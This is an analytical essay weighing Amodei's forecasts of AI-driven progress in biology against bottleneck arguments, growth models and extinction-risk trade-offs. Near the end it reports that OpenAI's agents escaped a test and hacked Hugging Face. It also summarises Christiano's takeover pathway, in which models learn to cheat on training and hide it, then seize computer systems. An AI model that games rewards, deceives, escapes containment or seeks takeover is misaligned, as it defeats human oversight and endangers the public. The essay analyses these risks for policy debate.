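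### Who has to supply the evidence

Who has to support the premises depends on the claim. People often conflate the claims that AI will cure most diseases, that it might, and that it is safe enough to build an AI to try.

A forecaster who says that a technology will arrive needs a strong case for every necessary step. To be 90 percent sure of a result that takes five steps, the forecaster must be about 98 percent sure of each on average. A critic only has to give a good reason to doubt one of them. But a critic who says that the technology won't arrive is also making a forecast, as Smalley did when he wrote that nanoscale robots would "never" arrive. He needed a reason to think that some step was almost certain to fail and that no other design could avoid that step. If neither side has good evidence, nobody should be confident either way.

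The claim that something might happen needs much less support. Whoever makes it has to describe a way it could happen that known science doesn't rule out, and give a rough probability, since "might" can mean one chance in ten or one in a billion. To rebut the claim, a critic needs evidence that the proposed way wouldn't work or that the chance is too small to affect anyone's decision.

Danaher thinks that the mere possibility of a good future can support weak optimism, and that without reliable probabilities neither optimism nor pessimism is fully warranted. But a bad future is also possible, so the same standard would support weak pessimism. AI might end poverty and it might end humanity, so we can't decide whether to build it from possibilities alone. Optimists and pessimists both need to estimate how likely these outcomes are.

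A claim that something is safe enough to attempt puts the main burden on the people who want to attempt it. They would expose others who never agreed to the risk, and they usually control the evidence. They also need more evidence than many people expect. If a test of *n* machines for a year produces no leak, the highest leak rate *p* that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, comes from

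(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the company runs 1,000 kitchen machines for a year and none leaks, the true rate could still be 3 leaks per 1,000 machines a year. Across 100 million homes, that would be 300,000 leaks a year. To support its figure of one in a million by testing alone, the company would need to run about three million machines for a year without a leak.

The critic, too, should raise an objection that evidence could answer. It is unreasonable to demand proof that there is no risk at all, because no experiment could provide it. The ecologist did better when she described how the bacteria could survive outdoors and said which results would change her mind.

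Waiting also does harm, which gives optimists a strong reply to any rule that makes developers wait. People go hungry while the company tests its machines, and a critic who wants a delay should estimate how many. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence as a project exposes more people and becomes harder to undo. A trial of 1,000 machines in sealed kitchens could go ahead on fairly weak evidence, because the company could switch them off and learn from the result, but delivery to 100 million homes would need stronger evidence.

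Trial and error fails if the first serious mistake might be permanent, as people who fear extinction from AI believe. The evidence then has to come from weaker systems and from analysis, and a developer who has evidence from neither hasn't shown that going ahead is safe enough. A developer may answer that a less careful rival will go ahead anyway. That is an argument that going ahead is the less bad choice, and it requires separate evidence of what the rival would do.

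Amodei makes two of these three kinds of claim in "Machines of Loving Grace". He predicts rapid progress in biology once powerful AI exists, and he thinks the rest of his vision might come true. He doesn't argue there that building powerful AI is safe enough. Pointing this out doesn't refute the essay, but a critic can fairly ask Anthropic for the argument, because the company is trying to build powerful AI.

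## Testing how fast and how far the benefits would come

Amodei's prediction for biology is easier to test than most optimistic forecasts because it includes a speed. He expects powerful AI to make progress in biology and medicine ten times faster, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of it into 5 to 10. A critic can grant that the AI exists and that nobody misuses it, then ask how much of the work could go at that pace.

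### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer's work does little good if the rest takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If AI works *s* times faster on steps that used to take a share *p* of the total time, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

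Suppose researchers developing a drug spend six years finding a target in the body and designing a molecule to act on it, then four years testing the molecule in patients. If AI makes the research ten times faster but the trials still take four years, development takes 4.6 years instead of ten, which is about 2.2 times faster. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Share of time AI can speed up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
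|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A tenfold gain is impossible unless *p* is at least 90 percent. In a ten-year project, everything AI can't speed up would have to fit into one year. Trials in patients often take six years or more, so the 60 percent in the example is optimistic.

Amdahl's law gives the time one drug takes from start to finish, but not how many drugs researchers can develop at once. A thousand AI laboratories working in parallel would still need 4.6 years, but might produce a thousand drugs in that time. The formula also keeps the length of the slow step fixed. If better methods cut the trials from four years to two, the total falls to 2.6 years and the speedup rises to 3.8 times.

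### How Amodei answers the bottleneck objection

Amodei relies on both of these points. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. He thinks people should ask how much additional intelligence would add, and he lists five things that could limit the gains when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the physical world, the available data, the predictability of complicated systems, people's laws and habits, and what physics allows.

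He therefore accepts that bottlenecks exist, but expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what now takes animal experiments. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress happening in five to ten years, because so many experiments could run at once.

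Amodei's forecast then depends on the longest chain of discoveries that must happen in order. If fifty years of biology contains a chain of eight, and each needs a year of experiments that nobody can shorten, the chain takes eight years and the forecast holds. A chain of twenty would take twenty years, however many AI researchers worked on it. Amodei thinks most major discoveries are independent of one another, but he doesn't estimate the length of the chain. A historian of biology could, and that would test his forecast much better than the general remark that science takes time.

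Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him, since a trial needs only about one twenty-fifth as many patients to detect an effect five times as large. He allows roughly a year of delay for a drug that works very well, and thinks regulators could have approved the Covid vaccines in two months instead of nine.

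Casgevy, the first approved treatment to use CRISPR gene editing, is a harder case for Amodei. Of the 31 sickle-cell patients whom doctors had followed for long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But doctors treated the first American sickle-cell patient in 2019, and regulators approved the treatment only in late 2023. When a treatment has a large effect, a trial needs fewer patients, but doctors must still wait a year to see whether each one stays well. The Covid trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. Amodei concedes something similar about ageing, since a drug could double the human lifespan without anyone being able to confirm it within the ten years his forecast covers.

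A simulation by a scientist at the drug company Pfizer gives a stricter limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled researchers who differ only in how well they choose which hypothesis to test. If a researcher spots the best hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random, and a share *r* of the hypotheses are worth testing, the chance that the next test is productive is

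*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

With *r* at 10 percent, a brilliant researcher (*β* = 0.9) succeeds in 91 percent of tests and an ordinary one (*β* = 0.1) in 19 percent, so the brilliant one progresses 4.8 times as fast. This advantage can never exceed ninefold, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital experiments, even a perfect chooser needed about 95 times as long to finish.

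These limits follow from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects which test is chosen but never how long it takes. Amodei mainly argues that AI would invent faster and better ways to measure living things, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation does show how modest the gain could be if he is wrong about that.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress can also slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the progress that each researcher produced halved about every 13 years.

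If biology follows the same pattern, fifty years of progress makes further discoveries about 14 times harder (2^(50/13)). Keeping progress at ten times today's pace would then take about 140 times today's research effort, and after a hundred years of progress it would take about 2,000 times.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Suppose a million people now do research in biology. Three million copies working at fifty times human speed would do 150 times as much thinking as those people. That is just enough for fifty years of progress in five, but far too little for a hundred years in ten unless the number of copies kept growing. So the finding by Bloom and colleagues casts doubt on the upper end of Amodei's range but doesn't rule out the lower end. Experiments are still the bigger obstacle, because extra thinking can't fully replace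 them.

### From better AI to a richer economy

Economists who ask what AI will do to growth often get much smaller numbers than Amodei's, partly because they ask about different machines. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, uses a rule called Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in productivity equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that companies would find it profitable to use for 23 percent of these within ten years, and that it would cut their cost by about 14.4 percent:

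0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent

Acemoglu's estimated gain is for the whole decade, which works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

Acemoglu took his figures for cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and he left out the possibility that AI would make scientific discoveries. His estimate was a good answer to anyone who expected the chatbots of 2024 to transform the economy by 2034, but it doesn't rebut Amodei, whose forecast assumes machines that can do a scientist's whole job.

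In newer models that allow for such machines, growth still rises slowly. Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He blames "weak links", tasks that limit everything that depends on them. For example, someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, however fast a computer can do them.

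Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy and nothing else changed:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, with zero meaning not at all. At one half, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for an AI that works instantly. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so at that value infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If AI took over all the thinking that people do at a computer, about a third of the economy, output would rise by 50 percent. That gain falls to less than 20 percent with Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, while at three quarters output more than triples. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is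 therefore about the value of *σ*, which few people outside economics have heard of.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with machines gradually taking over more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model omits would stop growth before then.

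Their measure of past automation is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT, which they asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and say how far machines had taken them over in each period. If the true rate were half what ChatGPT reported, the speed at which machines have outpaced people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to as little as 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between drafts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes a later version in which the fastest case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

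### The case for explosive growth

Growth of 30 percent a year would double the economy every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against such growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and put the chance that it happens by 2100 at about even. They have since co-founded a company that aims to automate work.

Their main argument starts from the fact that investors can pay for more machines but not for more people. A factory that doubles its machines but not its workers makes less than twice as much. If AI can do any job, a growing economy can also build AI workers, whose output pays for more AI. Doubling both workers and machines should then about double output, and technology also improves because some of the workers do research. Each round of growth is therefore faster than the last.

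This process continues even when ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues which implies that ten times as much research eventually only doubles productivity. But that gain adds to the output from all the extra workers and machines, so growth still accelerates. Critics who cite Bloom's finding against explosive growth must also argue that the number of researchers can't keep growing with the economy.

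The argument is much more vulnerable on cost. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even without better technology, growth could pass 30 percent if society invested a fifth of its output and the equipment for an AI worker cost $15,000. That price, which excludes robots, comes from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the price is $150,000, and society would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference would disappear in about eight years.

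Their results for partial automation show why economists and optimists can use similar models and disagree. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at 90 percent of tasks and *σ* is one half. Output rises tenfold by Jones and Tonetti's formula but a hundredfold by Erdil and Besiroglu's, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that everyone who loses a job moves into the remaining tasks. If only nurses and electricians were still needed, there would be ten times as many of them. Retraining takes years, so the gain would start closer to ten and could move towards a hundred. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough.

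Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Britain banned the export of textile machines from the 1780s, but smugglers got them out, and Parliament lifted the ban in the 1840s. This is good evidence that a valuable technology eventually spreads. But the ban lasted about sixty years, so the example gives little support to a forecast of results within ten.

They also complain that many critics give no numbers. For example, a critic may say that land or energy will run out, but not calculate how fast the economy could grow before then. The complaint is fair, and a critic of Amodei should have to give numbers too.

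### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

Some forecasts depend on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but predictions of runaway progress are older than computers. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining, and later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025.

David Thorstad gives the fullest philosophical reply in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't supply it. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the rest, and that chips and energy have physical limits. He also argues that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, steady improvement has required exponential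 growth in computing power, so each doubling adds only about as much skill as the one before.

The best reply is that diminishing returns don't settle whether progress speeds up or slows down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) frames the question as a rate of return, *r*, which is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Here we assume that AI does all the research and never runs short of chips.

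- If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of total research takes 13 percent less time than the one before: 12 months, then about 10, then 9. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years.
- If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer: 12 months, then about 14, then 16.

Published estimates of *r* for different kinds of software fall on both sides of one. Thorstad has shown that nobody should assume an explosion, but he hasn't shown that *r* is below one. The 2026 model helps his case by adding conditions for an explosion. AI has to become cheaper to run as well as more capable, or the number of automated researchers stops growing. If people still have to do some of the research, their speed limits how fast it can progress.

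Thorstad's argument matters most for Kurzweil and for those who fear a sudden takeover. It does little to weaken Amodei's forecast, because he assumes self-improvement will have only a limited effect on science. AI that improved steadily and then levelled off somewhat above the best human scientists could still cure many diseases.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be gradual. They separate the invention of a method from product development, people's first use of the products, and the slow changes organisations make to get the full benefit. For example, factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1890s but gained little from them until the 1920s, when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine.

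Organisations have good reason to wait before adopting AI where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently at a Michigan hospital, it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. By 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

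AI might spread faster than the electric motor did because, unlike a motor, a capable AI could help a company reorganise, train its staff and write its software. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Adoption inside OpenAI has been fast. At list prices, the median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400. But these researchers are among the easiest users to win over, because they build the tools and need no regulator's permission to use them.

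Figures for the wider economy fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Output per hour in the United States is still growing at roughly 2 percent a year, close to its post-war average, so there is no sign of a transformation yet. This doesn't mean the final effect will be small, because anyone judging electricity by the productivity figures for 1900 would have greatly underestimated it.

### Which bottlenecks have given way

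Mathematics has moved fastest. A proof needs no patients or laboratory, so *p* is close to 100 percent, and Amdahl's law allows an enormous gain. Checking proofs could still have slowed progress. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls human verification the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99 percent of the work, people's oversight of the last 1 percent limits the pace. Mathematicians can largely avoid that limit by having software check each step of a proof.

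AI has so far automated only part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

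If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go 1.9 times faster (1/0.54). OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests a similar figure. The median answer was that a team would give up 40 percent of its people to keep its coding agents for three months, which suggests that six people with agents are worth about ten without (a ratio of 1.7). Both calculations are crude. The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct. A gain of this size would be impressive, but far short of tenfold.

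People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. OpenAI also warned that part of the rise in success rates may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

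Computing power remains scarce, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles disappear. Safety work has also become a bottleneck. OpenAI paused some of its training work to strengthen security and monitoring after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Forecasts of rapid self-improvement seldom allow time for such pauses, which could get longer as agents become more capable.

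In medicine, the early steps of developing a drug have sped up much more than the trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a fatal lung disease. It published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients in 2025, about four years after choosing the candidate, and larger trials were still to come.

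None of this refutes Amodei, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. If he is right, the time between a new drug's first patient and its approval should then fall from several years to about one, including for diseases that progress slowly. If that time hardly changes while AI keeps getting better at designing molecules, the bottleneck remains.

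## Counting catastrophe, the division of gains and whether people want the result

If powerful AI had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, building it could be a mistake even if Amodei is right that it would cure most diseases within ten years of its arrival. A critic who raises this objection should say how much risk the benefits would justify, and economists have a way to work that out.

### Growth against extinction

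In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines that people can choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Running it for *T* years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. But the probability that humanity survives is e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. Jones sets *g* at 10 percent, five times the usual American rate, and *δ* at 1 percent, a figure he says he made up to illustrate the trade-off.

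He also needs a dollar value for a year of life. Americans value one at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10 percent, so the AI is worth running at first. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption to them. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss (1 percent × 10) then equals the 10 percent gain.

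How soon that happens depends on how much good extra money does. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. With a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can never rise above a certain ceiling. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the stopping points are:

- Logarithmic utility: 6 + ln *c* = 10, so *c* = 55. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4) = 33 percent.
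- Relative risk aversion of 2: 7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* = 1.57. Getting there takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.045) = 4.4 percent.

If the AI is twice as dangerous, the loss from running it for the first year equals 12 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is still only 10 percent, so nobody should run it. With logarithmic utility, the best policy changes from running the AI for 40 years to never running it when *δ* rises from 1 to 2 percent, and no expert can estimate the danger that precisely.

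In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people switch the AI on. He also assumes the AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What the AI delivers | Risk aversion of about 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
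| Infinite wealth at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2, a future without AI is worth 325 on the model's scale, one with 10 percent growth is worth 341.7, and one with infinite wealth is worth only 350 because of the ceiling. The highest risk that 10 percent growth would justify is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Halving the death rate as well makes the future worth 458 and raises that limit to 29 percent. By the same formula, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of 26 percent.

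So unless people's risk aversion is close to 1, almost the whole case for a large gamble comes from medicine, and it depends much more on Amodei's claims about curing disease than on forecasts of a richer economy. It also depends on what medicine would achieve without the dangerous AI. If safer tools would have cut the death rate by a quarter anyway, the 29 percent limit falls to 18.5 percent.

The typical superforecaster's risk estimate of 0.4 percent and the typical AI expert's 3 percent are both low enough that someone with a risk aversion of 2 who believed them should accept the gamble for the growth alone. Scott Alexander's estimate of 20 to 33 percent is far too high for that. Even if AI doubled lifespans, only the lower end of his range would be acceptable.

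Economists' estimates of risk aversion vary too widely to settle which column is right. Jones finds the first column unappealing because logarithmic utility implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. The model leaves out safety research, which could make waiting better. It also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would say extinction is worse because it also ends the future.

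### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, and roughly 800 million live in extreme poverty. If AI could prevent much of this death and poverty, delaying it by a year would also cause deaths, though nobody would attribute them to AI policy.

Bostrom, who is better known for warning about superintelligence, has also made this point. *against doom and pause ai*, a blog post, quotes his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because nearly everyone alive today will die within decades anyway.

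Some arithmetic shows how far this can go. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying in a given year. If AI kept everyone that healthy for good, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Someone with 40 years left, who cared only about the expected length of their own life, would then accept any risk of immediate death below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

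That compares building the AI now with never building it, whereas most people who worry about AI want to build it later and more safely. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, so an average person has a 99.25 percent chance of living to see an AI that arrives a year late. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a company builds the AI today and *r* if it waits a year. Waiting is better for that person if

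0.9925 × (1 − *r*) > 0.80, which means *r* < 19.4 percent

A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by only 0.6 percentage points. An 80-year-old, who has about a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, would need a reduction of 4.2 points. Old and sick people have the most to lose from delay, but even someone who would accept a 97 percent risk rather than never have the AI should be willing to wait if waiting makes the AI noticeably safer.

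Poor people also have more to gain from growth. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, the average American should refuse an AI with a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction. An American who consumes half as much should want to run it for 5.4 years, accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction. This result is uncomfortable for critics in rich countries who want everyone to wait. But the model can't be applied to much poorer people, because it implies that the billions who consume less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead, which is plainly false.

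Optimists also point out that technology removes dangers. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, a newsletter article by the pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis, says the real debate is whether standing still is riskier. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly and AI would remove all of it, delaying AI by ten years would add about a third of a percentage point of risk. Ord put the risk from AI itself at 1 in 10, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk by more than a third of a percentage point. AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely, in which case there would be less to lose by waiting.

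### Bostrom on safety before speed

Bostrom's main reason for putting safety first comes from his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He starts with an argument for hurrying. If people eventually settle other star systems, the number of lives they could support is so large that every second of delay loses an enormous number of them. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a delay of a few centuries would lose only a tiny share of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth

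0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years of delay

On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as one in a billion, whereas someone who cares only about their own life would need a reduction of 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's two arguments are consistent because the surgery comparison is about what is best for people who are already alive, while the 2003 paper gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Many people reject that weighting, and some also distrust any argument in which a tiny change in probability outweighs millions of deaths.

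Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. But this again assumes that people must have the AI now or never. If they could have the same medicine fifty years later with less danger, nearly all of those generations would still benefit. In a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden extended the model to allow for pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

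A pause helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. If one careful company pauses and its rivals carry on, the world may lose a year of that company's medical research without becoming any safer.

### Safety that markets don't supply

Optimists often expect companies to make AI safe because customers won't buy dangerous products. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, accepts that this works in many industries. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because a crash is public, happens at once and can cost the manufacturer billions. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, was soon repeating racist slurs it had learned from users. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment encouraged other companies to develop ways of making chatbots behave.

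Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people who never bought the product, as with polluted rivers. Nielsen expects much of the danger from superintelligence to be of this kind. A company that sells drug-design software can take credit for a new cancer treatment, but is unlikely to accept responsibility when someone else uses similar software to design a poison.

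Nielsen thinks the danger comes from knowledge itself. Someone who learns how to make a virus carry a gene safely into human cells also learns something about making viruses more harmful. One team trained an AI model, Evo 2, on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms but left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, then released the model openly. Nielsen is almost certain that further training would give the model the missing ability to handle those viruses, and gene therapists have a good commercial reason to want it.

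In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that obedient AI would not be enough to prevent catastrophe, because a doomsday cult could do terrible damage with an AI that did exactly what it was told. He fears what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Bill Joy had a similar fear in 2000, and Nielsen adds that superintelligence could find such recipes much faster than people would.

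Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen's best evidence that one might exist is that scientists have overlooked deadly possibilities before. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll, expecting it to explode with the force of 6 million tonnes of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. Fallout made many people ill and killed some.

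Nielsen compares making AI safe to making matches safe. People prevent fires mainly by changing everything around the match, with building codes, alarms and materials that don't burn easily. By one estimate, the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. He wants similar protection against engineered viruses and other new weapons, but admits nobody has a full programme for it. Effective protection usually involves surveillance, which gives power to whoever controls it.

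The comparison works best for models like Evo 2 that anyone can download. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but a match manufacturer can't. Nielsen might answer that someone will eventually release an equally capable model. Even if so, the safeguards on the first model give governments and companies time to build other defences, and the important question is whether they do so before that release.

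### What a risk critic has to specify

Nielsen believes people will probably discover recipes for ruin, but he gives no probability and says a full argument would take far more space than his essay allows. He concedes that it is reasonable to demand more than intuition. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, they could name the material involved and explain how a chain reaction in it would release a large amount of energy.

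A critic who wants a warning to affect a decision should provide five things. The ecologist's objection to the kitchen machine lacked some of them, so suppose she does more work.

1. Pathway: a machine leaks, its bacteria survive in the soil, and the colony spreads into farmland and kills crops.
2. Probability: she had already estimated 15 living colonies a year. She now finds that about 1 in 1,000 would spread out of control, which makes 0.015 a year.
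3. Severity: a colony that spreads would cause a famine that kills 20 million people.
4. Reversibility: nobody could remove the bacteria once they had spread.
5. Defences: the company could engineer a strain that needs a nutrient found only inside the machine. This would take a year and prevent 99 percent of the colonies.

The expected harm is 0.015 × 20,000,000 = 300,000 deaths a year. If the machine saves 500,000 people a year from hunger, the company can fairly say that it does more good than harm. But the new strain would reduce the expected deaths to 3,000 a year. Waiting a year for it would mean 500,000 more deaths from hunger, but would then save 297,000 lives every year, which makes up for the delay in less than two years. The company was therefore wrong to deliver the machines now, even though its forecast of the benefits was right.

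Nobody could compare her leaks with hunger without the figure for severity, and her argument would have favoured the company if she had left out the defence. Critics of AI often leave out defences, perhaps because a danger seems less alarming once someone has described how to reduce it.

Paul Christiano covered all five in his Hinton Lectures, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises. His pathway begins with training that rewards models for high scores, which teaches some of them to cheat and hide it. Large numbers of such models could then take over computer systems and perhaps overthrow a government. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast as they can. He also explains why switching the machines off would be harder than it sounds, and proposes defences that include shared safety standards, international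 coordination and slowing down.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. OpenAI's agents did break out of a test and hack Hugging Face, and Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Researchers can look for both traits in later models, and what they find could strengthen or weaken his argument. The coin-flip estimate is an expert's judgement, and someone who accepts the whole pathway could still reasonably put the chance at 5 percent.

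### Who gets the gains

In Jones's model, everyone receives the average gain, but critics who worry about power expect a few people to take most of the gains. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan argues that most people need to know how AI will change the economy and the distribution of power, not which company wins the race to each benchmark. He urges the left to prepare for these changes as it would for a hurricane, without waiting to find out whether the forecasts are right.

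In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. In medieval England, better mills and ploughs mostly enriched lords and the Church. When a dean named Herbert built his own windmill in Suffolk in 1191, the abbot who controlled local milling made him pull it down. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seeds, made the American South much richer after 1793, but it also led planters to extend slavery across the region.

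Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from a technology when it makes them more useful, usually by creating new tasks, and when they have enough bargaining power to claim part of the proceeds. Both conditions held in rich countries for about thirty years after the Second World War, when car factories needed more engineers, clerks and mechanics, and unions were strong. Acemoglu and Johnson think companies have since put too much effort into replacing workers, and that AI will continue this trend unless governments and unions push it in another direction.

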